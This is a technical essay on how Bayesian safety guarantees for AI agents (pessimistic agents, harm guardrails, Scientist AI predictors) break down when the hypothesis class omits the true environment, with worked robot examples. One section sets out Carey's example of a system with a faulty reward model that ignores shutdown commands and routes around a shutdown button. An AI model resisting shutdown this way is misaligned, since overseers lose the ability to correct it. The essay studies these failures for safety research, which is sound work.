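Another way to keep an agent safe is to have it imitate a human, and Ebtekar and Cohen mention two such designs. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies an imitator that refuses to act when it has Knightian uncertainty (uncertainty that no single probability distribution captures) about what the human would do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that maximizes reward while staying close to a demonstrated human policy, to avoid any action the human would never take.

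The argument about disaster versions also explains why an unprecedented situation is difficult for a Bayesian imitator. If its models of the mentor include all programs, then for every model there is another that makes the same predictions until some event E and quite different ones afterwards.

Suppose the second model's program is 20 bits longer and the prior halves with each bit. When E first happens, the second model still has about a millionth of the weight of the first. Even if the human would never do the strange behavior, the imitator therefore gives it a probability of up to about one in a million, which is too small to matter much for pure imitation.

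It matters much more if a reward-maximizing agent only has to stay close to the imitator's predictions. Closeness is commonly measured by KL divergence, which is larger when the agent's actions are less probable under the imitator. Suppose the imitator treats the agent's past actions as if the human had taken them, as a language model does with the text before it. Beginning the strange behavior adds about 20 bits to the divergence. Each further step is then evidence for the second model, so the imitator soon assigns the behavior high probability and the remaining steps add almost nothing. The total stays near 20 bits for a million steps. If the agent had to stay close to the actual human, an action that the human would never take would make the divergence infinite.

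An imitator that refuses to act under Knightian uncertainty avoids this. One rule with this effect gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible mentor-model assigns to it, and asks the human mentor with the remaining probability. If one model gives "left" and "right" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.2 and 0.8, the imitator goes left with probability 0.2, goes right with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.7. If the mentor would never go right and a correct model is in the plausible set, the imitator never goes right either. This guarantee depends on realizability for the mentor. If every plausible model is wrong in the same way, their predictions match, no probability remains for asking, and the imitator acts without help.

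The Golden Handcuffs agent can reach a similar result without a model of the mentor, because Ebtekar and Cohen's corollary can cover the event "an action that every mentor gives probability zero". Like Cohen and Hutter's Corollary 12, this works for mentors that are short programs but is unlikely to help with a human mentor.

### A harm bound that needs the true theory

The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's proposed actions and rejects those that are too likely to cause harm. The guardrail keeps a posterior over theories, which play the same role as world-models. It rejects an action if any plausible theory gives a probability of harm above a set limit.

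To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them by posterior weight. A theory qualifies if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all the theories down to and including itself. The robot's four world-models serve as an example, with invented harm estimates and α = 0.1:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Share of running total | Predicted chance of harm in the yard |
|---|---|---|---|
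| The yard is clear | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| The yard is crowded | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| The gate locks behind the robot | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| The robot is about to fail for good | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The first three theories qualify, so the guardrail takes 0.90 as its estimate. With a limit of 0.1, it rejects the trip through the yard.

Bengio and colleagues write P(i*) for the true theory's prior. They prove that if α is below δ × P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the plausible set at every step, so the true chance of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate. The proof uses the martingale result behind the 2020 theorem: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ × P(i*). Because no running total exceeds 1, any theory with a weight of at least α qualifies for the plausible set. With P(i*) = 0.01 and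 δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0005.

If P(i*) = 0, α would have to be below zero, but the definition of the plausible set requires α to be positive. Choosing a smaller α doesn't help, because the true theory's posterior weight is always zero, so the theory never enters the plausible set. The guardrail may still be right by luck if some false theory in the set predicts at least as much harm as the true one, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

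The two safety results differ because they bound different things. Ebtekar and Cohen limit what the agent does, which they can work out from its prior. The guardrail is supposed to bound the real probability of harm for any proposed action, familiar or new. That probability depends on the real world, so a bound on it isn't guaranteed if every theory in the class is false.

Bengio and colleagues briefly consider the case where the true theory is outside the class. If observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the posterior can settle on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, a measure of average predictive error. This helps with ordinary predictions but not necessarily with predicting harm. A theory that gives a very rare harm a tenth of its true probability loses little accuracy on average, so it may be the closest theory available even though it badly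 underestimates the danger.

Their experiment satisfies realizability by construction. An agent chooses among ten options whose average rewards depend on a hidden string of ten bits, and an episode ends in an "explosion" if any reward is too high. The guardrail starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible strings, so the true string is always among them. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, which prevented explosions but left the agent with little reward. The theorem gives no guarantee here unless α is below about 0.001. At larger values, the guardrail overestimated harm more often than the theorem guarantees, but for options with a true 50% chance of explosion, it usually underestimated the danger when α was large. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the hidden string is missing from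 the guardrail's list.

### The Scientist AI predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains the world and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. One suggested use is as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems. A predictor for such a guardrail would need a very broad class of theories.

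Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require realizability for the predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a neural network trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language, mathematics and code. At least one causal model in the class must be correct, and the prior must give every model in the class some weight. They defend this requirement by pointing out that the models can be programs of any length, which should be enough to express every known scientific model.

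They also concede that the posterior "can be mistaken under misspecification, insufficient data, or a bad prior", so an honest predictor can still be wrong. By "honest" they mean that the predictor reports what the posterior implies and doesn't choose its answers for their effects.

Their definition of caution has the same limitation. A predictor fails to be cautious on a question when it is very confident and the posterior is not, for example when it predicts above 95% and the posterior gives less than 90%. If the posterior is confidently wrong, a predictor that gives the same answer counts as cautious. Even under this definition, the guarantee covers most questions, not all. Bengio and colleagues compare the remaining cases to established scientific theories that fail when an experiment first tests them in new conditions.

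Another requirement, which bears directly on open-world novelty, is that every future variable must share its causal mechanism with some past variable. Bengio and colleagues justify this by the constancy of natural laws. New events would then be new combinations of old mechanisms. This is plausible for basic physics but less obvious for a model written in everyday terms, where a new kind of machine or institution may follow rules that no earlier variable followed.

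The safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. It groups possible predictors by their training loss, which measures their distance from the posterior. The bound is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, multiplied by the most that training can increase such a fraction. The proof of this inequality doesn't use realizability. But a predictor counts as dangerous only if deploying it would raise the risk of harm too much according to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards, and they separately require that deploying the exact posterior behind its guardrail be safe enough.

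This matters because their case for safety depends on harmful errors being hard to coordinate. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 important turns with each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). This is their illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single missing hypothesis could produce all 10,000 errors. If no model in the class describes how the conversations harm people, the posterior may underestimate the risk on every turn, and a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would make the same mistake each time.

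## What happens to caution when the true environment has no prior weight?

If the true environment has no prior weight, the agent can usually still update its world-models by Bayes' rule, but at best the weight settles on the models that are least wrong. A pessimistic agent then plans against the most pessimistic of several wrong models, so it is cautious only if at least one of them predicts enough harm.

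Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for each completed run and 0.1 for each run in which its motor fails. It can also leave a parcel to a slower courier, which always earns 0.7. Its hypothesis class has three world-models with equal priors, and they differ only in the chance of a motor failure. The true chance is 0.001, so one of the models is correct so far. After 500 runs without a failure, the weights are as follows (all numbers here are invented):

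| Failure chance in the model | Posterior weight | Expected reward of a run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98.9% | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 0.991 |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ % | 0.91 |

The depot now fits a new type of motor that fails in half of all runs. The robot can see that the motor is new, but each model assigns the new motor the same failure chance as the old one. A run is really worth 0.55, less than the courier's 0.7.

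At β = 0.95 the pessimistic set contains only the 0.001 model, so the robot uses the new motor. It also never consults its mentor, because no model in the class gives any plan a higher value than the robot already expects.

Raising β to 0.99 adds the 0.01 model to the set, and a β extremely close to 1 adds the 0.1 model as well. Even then, the worst failure chance the robot considers is 0.1. A run still looks worth 0.91, so the robot prefers it to the courier. If the random number in the deferral rule is uniform between 0 and 2, the robot consults its mentor on at most about 4.5% of runs. No value of β can make the robot consider a failure chance of 0.5, because no model in the class predicts that chance.

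### The posterior moves toward the nearest model

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions a misspecified posterior eventually concentrates on a particular set of models. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the subject, credits Berk's work with helping to establish that these are the models nearest the truth in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true distribution P and a model Q, this is

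D(P‖Q) = the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

The result is in bits. It is zero only if the model gives every outcome its true probability, and infinite if the model rules out an outcome that can happen. For the new motor, the divergences are 3.98 bits for the 0.001 model, 2.33 for the 0.01 model and 0.74 for the 0.1 model.

Over many runs, the weight of the nearer of two models grows relative to the other's by an average factor of 2^d per run, where d is the difference between their divergences in bits. The 0.1 model is 1.59 bits nearer than the 0.01 model, so its relative weight roughly triples with each run.

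After 500 safe runs, the 0.1 model has very little weight. If exactly half of the runs with the new motor then fail, the 0.01 model takes the lead after two failures, and the 0.1 model overtakes it only after 22. From then on, the 0.1 model has almost all the weight. It is the best model available, but it still underestimates the chance of failure by a factor of five.

The robot's behavior doesn't improve, because a run is worth 0.91 even in the 0.1 model. It keeps using the motor forever and earns an average of 0.55 per run, while a mentor who always used the courier would earn 0.7. The robot almost stops deferring, as in Cohen and Hutter's performance results, but unlike in those results, it never does as well as its mentor.

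The convergence results also have conditions. Berk's set of nearest models can have more than one member, and he gave an example in which the posterior never converges. His later paper, *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970), gives conditions under which it settles on a single point, without assuming that the model is right. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a version for very large classes. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the nearest model has a finite divergence, the prior puts enough weight close to that model, and the class isn't too complex. A pessimistic agent's environment can depend on the whole history, so even the first of these conditions will often fail.

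Jewson adds that more data usually can't fix misspecification, although it reduces the influence of a bad prior. Misspecification also changes what posterior probabilities mean. With a correct model and enough data, a range that holds 95% of the posterior also contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. This isn't guaranteed when the model is wrong, so a pessimistic set with 95% of the posterior weight doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of containing a good description of the world.

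### Posteriors that never settle

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which two models are equally near the truth. The coin is fair, but one model gives it a 0.2 chance of heads and the other gives it 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.8 model by four, and each tail divides them by four.

After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 2²⁰, or about a million to one, in favor of the 0.8 model. A fair coin produces a split at least this uneven in more than a third of all sets of 100 flips. An agent with β = 0.999 would then leave the 0.2 model out of its pessimistic set, even though both models are equally bad. The favored model can change again with more flips, and the posterior usually puts nearly all its weight on whichever model is ahead.

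Misspecification can also slow learning when one model is better. If the chance of heads is 0.6, the 0.8 model is nearer the truth, but after 50 flips the posterior still has about a 10% chance of favoring the 0.2 model. If the chance of heads is 0.8, so that one model is correct, this probability is about 2 in 100,000.

The agent can also keep updating its posterior when no model describes the pattern in the observations. Suppose an agent assumes that a coin has some fixed chance of heads and starts with all values equally likely. If the coin strictly alternates, the agent's estimate settles at one half, which is the best estimate in the class but misses the pattern.

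Now suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of a long run of heads, about two thirds of all flips have been heads, so the agent gives heads a probability of about 2/3. The next run is all tails, and by its end the estimate has fallen to about 1/3, just before an even longer run of heads.

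The estimate swings between these two values forever, even as the posterior narrows. After about a million flips, the posterior's standard deviation is roughly 0.0005, yet its center moves from 1/3 to 2/3 during the next million. A pessimistic agent with these models would plan for a narrow range of values that will soon be wrong. Cohen and Hutter's performance proofs depend on convergence that doesn't happen here.

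### Extra models can make inference worse

Grünwald and van Ommen also found that a Bayesian method can make serious errors in an ordinary statistical problem with independent observations. In their main experiment, the method predicts a number Y from up to 50 input variables. The true value of Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus random noise with mean zero.

In every model in the class, the noise has the same variance everywhere. In the version where this is true of the data, that variance is 1/40. In the misspecified version, each data point has a 50% chance of being "easy", with all the inputs and Y exactly zero. The other points are like those in the first version but with twice the noise variance, so the average variance is the same. The class still contains a model with the right four inputs and the right coefficients, and this model is the nearest to the truth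 in KL divergence.

The Bayesian method performed very well when its assumption about noise was correct. When that assumption was wrong, the posterior favored models with far too many inputs. Over 30 repetitions, the method's average squared error was about three times that of the best model until it had around 100 data points. The method was also overconfident, predicting smaller errors than it made.

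The method recovered with enough data, but took much longer when the class allowed 100 inputs instead of 50. When the assumption about noise was correct, the extra inputs made no noticeable difference. The results suggest that the method might never recover with infinitely many inputs, though Grünwald and van Ommen didn't prove this. Grünwald and Langford had already proved that permanent failure can occur in a more artificial classification problem.

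Grünwald and van Ommen describe their setup as "evilly chosen" and say that whether real data cause similar trouble needs more study. Their experiment still shows that the posterior may put its weight on worse models for a long time, even when the class contains one good enough for the task.

### Why good predictions do not ensure good actions

The Bayesian forecasts in this experiment did well on log-loss, a common measure equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. Lower log-loss is better. Until about 100 data points, the Bayesian forecast had a lower total log-loss than the best single model. After about 90 points, its lead was so large that it would have had a probability below one in ten trillion if the prior and models had been right.

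This was possible because the forecast averaged over many models. The averaged forecast was very certain at the easy points, where Y was always zero, and this greatly reduced its log-loss. At the other points it predicted the wrong mean for Y, but this increased its log-loss by a smaller amount. The forecast therefore had a low overall log-loss but a high squared error. No single model in this class could do this, because for each one a nearly optimal log-loss implies a nearly optimal squared error.

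A guarantee on log-loss doesn't depend on realizability. The average of the robot's three model forecasts assigns any sequence of outcomes at least one third of the probability that any one model assigns it. Its total log-loss therefore exceeds the best model's by at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, over any number of runs and in any environment.

This guarantee does little to improve the robot's decisions. It compares the forecast with the best model in the class, and under the best model of the new motor, a run still looks better than the courier. It also covers only outcomes that the robot has observed. If the robot had always used the courier, its forecasts could have been perfect no matter how wrong its models of motors were.

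The pessimistic agent plans with individual models, not with their averaged forecast. Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment shows that the average can predict well even when the models with the most weight are poor. In that case, the agent may plan with poor models.

One repair is to learn more slowly. Bayes' rule multiplies a model's weight by the probability the model gave to the observed outcome. The slower method first raises that probability to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the weights never change. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. In their experiments with misspecified models, it avoided most of the excess error, and it did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes in the main experiment with a correct model. Jewson reviews other repairs, including methods that replace log-loss with a measure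 of error that matters more for the task.

Slower learning makes the robot a little more cautious but doesn't solve its problem. With η = 0.1, the weights after 500 safe runs are 60.9%, 38.7% and 0.3%, so at β = 0.95 the set contains the 0.01 model as well as the 0.001 model. But even with η = 0, no model in the class has a failure chance above 0.1. A different measure of error can't help before the new motor has run, because the robot has no data about the motor.

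### A wrong reward model can override a shutdown command

Misspecification can also affect an agent's willingness to give up control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an AI system that is unsure what a person wants can have a reason to obey a shutdown command, because the command is evidence about what the person wants. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) used a small invented game to show that this reason can disappear if the system's reward model is wrong.

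In the game, the person has one of two possible sets of preferences, each with probability one half. The system doesn't know which, and can choose between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one:

| Person's preferences | True value of the risky action | Value in the faulty reward model |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| θ = 1 | −50 | 54 |

With probability 0.1, the system has the faulty reward model, which contains a single sign error. In that case it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, because that action looks better than the safe one under both sets of preferences. With probability 0.05, the system has the faulty model and θ is 1, so the person loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. The other cases contribute at most 1.9, so the person's expected result is negative.

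Adding a shutdown button doesn't help. A command to shut down can change the system's estimate of θ, but the faulty system values continuing at 2 or 54 and shutting down at zero, so it ignores the command in both cases. Carey points out that the earlier theorems assume the system has a correct posterior over θ, which this system lacks.

Carey's system maximizes expected reward rather than acting pessimistically, but pessimism about θ wouldn't help, since the lower of its two estimates for the risky action is still 2. As with the robot's motor, even the worst hypothesis in the class is too favorable.

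The result changes if the designers hard-code the system to obey the command. The person can then order the safe action first and order a shutdown if the system starts the risky one. This earns 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can take a route around the shutdown button, it does, and the person again expects to lose. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as few assumptions as possible, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. The pessimistic agent's deferral rule depends on much more, because it uses values calculated from all of the agent's hypotheses.

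### What survives if every model has a disaster version

The pessimistic agent can keep some of its caution even when its prior gives the true environment no weight. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety proof pairs every world-model with a version of it in which disaster occurs, and the same idea works for the agent with a pessimistic set. The argument below is an original derivation from two steps in Cohen and Hutter's proof, not a published theorem.

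Suppose the robot's designers transfer 1% of each model's prior weight to a twin, which differs from its model only in predicting zero reward forever once the robot has used the new motor. Until then, the twins together keep exactly 1% of the weight. After 500 safe runs with the old motor, the ranking is:

| World-model | Posterior weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 model | 97.94% | 97.94% |
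| 0.01 model | 1.06% | 99.00% |
| Twin of the 0.001 model | 0.99% | 99.99% |
| Twin of the 0.01 model | 0.01% | 100.00% |

The 0.1 model and its twin have negligible weight. At β = 0.995 the pessimistic set includes the twin of the 0.001 model, so the worst-case value of using the new motor is zero. The courier still has a worst case of 0.7, so the robot chooses it. The robot may also defer to the mentor, with probability up to about 15% per parcel, if it expects the mentor would use the motor successfully. If every available action used the new motor, all plans would have a worst case of zero and the robot would always defer. At β = 0.95 the set still contains only the 0.001 model, so the robot uses the motor.

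The general argument applies to any finite class and any event E if the class contains each model's twin for E. The argument has three steps.

1. Let ν be any world-model, true or false, and let ν_E be its twin. As with μ and μ_E in the 2020 proof, the ratio of their weights keeps its prior value after any history h in which E hasn't happened:

   w(ν_E | h) / w(ν | h) = w(ν_E) / w(ν)

2. Put models that make the same predictions until E into one group, together with the twin they share. The twin's share of its group's weight stays constant until E happens. Let δ be the smallest such share in any group. The class is finite, so δ is above zero, and all the twins together always have at least δ of the posterior.

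3. If β is at least 1 − δ, the twins together have too much weight for all of them to be outside the pessimistic set. At least one is inside, and as in the 2020 proof, the agent then avoids causing E or defers.

None of these steps involves the true environment. The argument needs only that at least one model assigns a probability above zero to what has happened so far. The result also holds with certainty, not just with high probability as in the 2020 theorem.

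The required β can also be lower, and 0.99 is enough in the robot's class. If the 0.001 model were true for both motors, the 2020 theorem would apply to the same class, but it would need a β of about 0.99997 for 99% assurance. That theorem depends on the weight of the true model's twin, which starts with only a third of the twins' weight and might lose some of it. Here it doesn't matter which twin is in the set.

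The second step relies on the class being finite. In an infinite class, the twins' shares could shrink toward zero from one group to the next, and the posterior could then move toward groups whose twins have almost no weight. Designers can prevent this by giving every twin the same fixed share.

They must also choose the events in advance. If each event needs its own twins with 1% of the weight, there is room for fewer than 100 events. One set of twins could instead predict zero reward after any event on a long list, but the first listed event that proved harmless would refute all these twins and end the protection against the rest.

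### What the twins do not prevent

The twins protect only against the first occurrence of an event. Suppose the robot defers and its mentor tries the new motor once. Even a failed run earns 0.1, so every twin's prediction is wrong and its weight drops to zero. At β = 0.995, the set then contains only the 0.001 and 0.01 models, whether or not the run succeeded. The robot considers a run worth at least 0.991 and starts using the motor itself. Twins that predict disaster only after the second or third use would delay the loss of protection, but each needs a share of the prior.

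A twin's event also has to be identifiable from the agent's history. If the depot changed the motor overnight and the robot's sensors didn't record the motor's type, the next run would look like all the others. None of the robot's models could describe the event "the first run with the new motor", so the twins would never predict a disaster. The designers would have to think of the missing feature and add a sensor for it before a twin could help.

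Misspecification can also make an agent defer forever. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 at every step, and its models differ only in how long its battery lasts. For each positive whole number k, one model with prior 2^-k predicts a reward of 1 for k steps and 0 after that. In reality, staff recharge the battery every night, which none of the models allow for.

After any number of steps t, the robot has ruled out every model in which the battery lasts less than t steps. The model in which the battery has just run out has half of the remaining weight, so it is in the pessimistic set at any β. In that model, the reward is zero whatever the robot does, so the robot defers at every step from the second onward. Each new reward rules out one such model, and the next takes its place. Every model's weight eventually falls to zero, so Cohen and Hutter's proof that deferral becomes rare doesn't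 apply.

Even a tiny prior on the truth would solve this problem. If the model with nightly recharging had a prior of one in a million, it would hold about 97% of the posterior after 26 steps. At β = 0.95 it would be the only model in the set, and the deferrals would stop.

Finally, the agent's observations can rule out every model in its class. If the longest battery life in the class were 1,000 steps, the reward at step 1,001 would do this, and Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. Kleijn and van der Vaart define this ratio as zero, which leaves every model with no weight. There would then be no pessimistic set, so Cohen and Hutter's definition of the agent wouldn't specify an action.

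Designers could add a rule that hands control to the mentor in this case. They could also require every model to give every possible observation at least a small probability, so no observation can refute them all. The posterior would then always exist, but the agent would keep acting on its least bad models after observations that should have shown the whole class was wrong.

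## Can the hypothesis class be made large enough to contain the truth?

One remedy for a wrong hypothesis class is to enlarge it. If the delivery robot's class had covered every world a computer can simulate, it would have included a correct model of the new motor. This works best when the environment is much simpler than the agent. It is harder to apply when the environment contains other learners, or when the agent is a small part of the world it has to describe.

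### Every world-model that a program can approximate

The class that Cohen and Hutter consider large enough consists of the semicomputable world-models. "Semicomputable" is one of several terms for how well a program can approximate a number:

| Level | What some program can do |
|---|---|
| Estimable | Compute the number to within any error chosen in advance |
| Lower semicomputable | Produce estimates that rise toward the number, with no known error |
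| Limit-computable | Produce estimates that may rise or fall but eventually approach the number, with no known error |

Each level includes the one above it. Designers might prefer to admit only estimable world-models, but no program can list exactly those, because there is no general way to tell which programs will always finish their calculations. The semicomputable class avoids this problem by also admitting programs that may run forever.

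The case for this class is strong. It contains every rule that can be written as a program, with or without random elements, including rules under which a motor fails in half of all runs or staff recharge a battery every night. The depot would fall outside the class only if it behaved in a way that no program can approximate. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that almost all infinite sequences of zeros and ones are uncomputable, but a designer would need some reason to think that the depot generates one.

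The main difficulty with such a large class is computation. Cohen and Hutter warn that with so few assumptions they can't ensure that the posterior is feasible to compute. The best-studied agent with this kind of class is AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent that maximizes its average reward over all the models. Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that AIXI is not even limit-computable, which means that no program can make successive guesses that are sure to settle on AIXI's choices. Some agents that come within a small margin of the best value are limit-computable, but there is no way to tell when such a program's current answer is good enough.

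A large class can also give the true environment very little prior weight, which weakens the 2020 safety guarantee. If the prior halves with each additional bit of program length, the shortest program for the depot and its staff is 1,000 bits long, and c_E is 0.01, then 99% assurance requires 1 − β to be below about 10⁻³⁰⁵. Ebtekar and Cohen's later safety theorem avoids this problem.

### A best reply outside the class

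An agent with a universal class usually isn't in that class. AIXI's class contains only semicomputable models, all of which are limit-computable. AIXI is not limit-computable, so an environment that displays the choices of a second AIXI lies outside the first one's class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) remarks that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, a condition that two equally powerful agents can't both meet.

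Kalai and Lehrer introduced the grain of truth problem into game theory in 1993, as Wyeth and colleagues recount. They studied players who repeatedly play the same game together. Each player chooses the best strategy given its beliefs, and those beliefs include a "grain of truth", meaning some prior probability on the strategies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer showed that such players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of players whose beliefs range over that class.

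A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the difficulty. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With invented numbers, a player's rewards are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Player defects | 1 | 0.2 |

Leike and colleagues begin with a class of "trigger" strategies. Each one cooperates until a set round, which may never come, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A Bayesian player who believes the other's strategy is in this class does best to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever. This best reply is also a trigger strategy, so it is in the class.

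Now add tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose one player has defected in both of the first two rounds, and the other hit back in the second. The first player thinks that the other is equally likely to be playing tit for tat or a trigger strategy. With γ = 0.9, there are two simple plans:

- Defect forever, which is worth 0.2 against either opponent.
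- Cooperate for two rounds, then continue only if the other player has started cooperating again. This is worth 0.54 against tit for tat and about 0.16 against a trigger strategy, or 0.35 on average.

The offer of peace is better, but no strategy in the enlarged class makes it, because trigger strategies keep defecting after a defection and tit for tat answers each defection with another. The best reply is therefore outside the class. If the designers add it, the players must consider a new opponent, and the best reply may change again.

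*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the general situation with two players, Alice and Bob. Suppose each assumes the other's strategy belongs to a certain class, and each uses a learner that does well against every strategy in that class. If the learner is not itself in the class, at least one of them faces an opponent that their hypotheses leave out.

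### Why the players need to randomize

Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can satisfy four conditions at once in certain repeated games. As Wyeth and colleagues summarize them, the conditions are:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions, give another strategy in the class.
- For every strategy that randomizes, the class has a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
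- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

The theorem covers matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If the second player's choices are predictable, a first player who learns to predict them will win every round, and the second player's strategy is then far from a best reply. Both can predict well and reply well only if they randomize. The theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better in any single round.

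A Bayesian player, however, has no reason to randomize unless two actions have exactly the same value. Foster and Young used this fact to prove another impossibility result. If nature adds a tiny random amount to each reward, ties have probability zero, so the players don't randomize, and they fail either to predict each other or to reply well.

### Reflective oracles

Programs that reason about each other can also get stuck in an infinite regress. If Alice's program runs Bob's to see what he will do, and Bob's runs Alice's, neither ever finishes. Leike and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs without running them.

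A query consists of a program, an input and a threshold p. The oracle returns 1 if the program outputs 1 on that input with probability above p, and 0 if the probability is below p. The programs can query the same oracle, so its answers must also be right for programs that depend on those answers.

This seems to lead to a paradox. A program could query the oracle about itself with a threshold of one half, then output the opposite of the answer. The oracle would be wrong if it always returned 1, because the program would then always output 0, and also wrong if it always returned 0, because the program would then always output 1. Returning 1 with probability 0.3 doesn't work either, because the program would then output 1 with probability 0.7, which is above the threshold, so the oracle should have returned 1 every time.

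The oracle is consistent only if it returns 1 exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability one half, which equals the threshold. The definition sets no answer for that case, so the oracle may choose at random.

The oracle also handles programs that never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must return 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, but it can return either for thresholds in between. An agent can try different thresholds to find a point where the answer switches, say 0.4, and treat that as the probability of a 1. This makes every program a complete world-model, and a program can list all of these models.

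Choosing an action takes one more query. To compare actions *a* and *b*, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of *a* − value of *b* + 1) / 2

and queries the oracle with a threshold of one half. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle returns 1 and the agent takes *a*. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and so the agent may randomize.

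Leike and colleagues take as their class all the world-models that a program with this oracle can define. They prove that the prior-weighted average of these models is also in the class, and that a program with the oracle can carry out an optimal policy for any model in the class. It follows (Corollary 24) that for every lower semicomputable prior over the class, some program with the oracle can act as the Bayes-optimal agent. An environment that contains such agents is therefore in the class, and each agent can assign the others positive prior probability.

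The class avoids Nachbar's theorem by violating the third condition. Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy that, in round *t*, queries the oracle about the *t*-th program on a numbered list and does the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic strategy is on that list, so in some round it takes an action that the constructed strategy never takes in that round. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply because the class is countable, which rules out adding arbitrary real numbers to the rewards. The oracle can also complete unfinished programs in a way that makes two values exactly equal. This answer is satisfactory within the theory, but it depends on exact ties, which would be a fragile basis for a physical machine.

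No program can compute a reflective oracle, but one such oracle is limit-computable. Leike and colleagues construct it with a search that answers the first *k* queries with limited precision, checks the answers by running the programs for *k* steps, and then extends the list. When no consistent extension exists, the search backtracks. The answers eventually settle, though no one can tell when. Agents that use this oracle are also limit-computable, unlike AIXI.

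### What a grain of truth secures

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee that the agents will act well. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesian players don't know that they are playing matching pennies. The first repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds and could win them all by always showing heads. The second could win two thirds by always showing tails. Each player's prior assigns a high probability to receiving zero reward forever after any departure from the current pattern, so neither player changes its play to test this belief.

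Cohen and Hutter's disaster models have the same structure. These models prevent unprecedented events in their agent, but without a mentor the models could also keep the agent in a poor routine forever. Leike and colleagues solve the problem with more exploration. Each agent uses Thompson sampling to choose a world-model, then follows the best policy for that model for some time. If every agent does this, each agent's policy eventually becomes nearly the best reply to the others' policies. This exploration can itself be dangerous in a world with traps.

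Wyeth and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution for the players Kalai and Lehrer studied, who were ordinary Bayesians in a known game. Wyeth and colleagues supply one for any computable repeated game. If all players hold suitable beliefs over the class, then for any small margin ε, from some point on they play much as they would in an equilibrium where no one could gain more than ε by switching strategies. The players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, impatient players end up showing each side about half the time, even though their decision rule doesn't require them to randomize.

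The class is also broad enough to contain every estimable environment, and with a suitable oracle, all its members have limit-computable probabilities. The agents can begin without knowing that any other players exist.

The main weakness is that all the players must use the same oracle. An oracle makes many arbitrary choices, both at exact thresholds and for programs that never finish. If Bob's oracle makes different choices from Alice's, his strategy may not be in her class. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify, although they suggest that members of a common culture might share something similar. The assumption matters less when only one agent uses an oracle, because the true environment then only needs to be in that agent's class.

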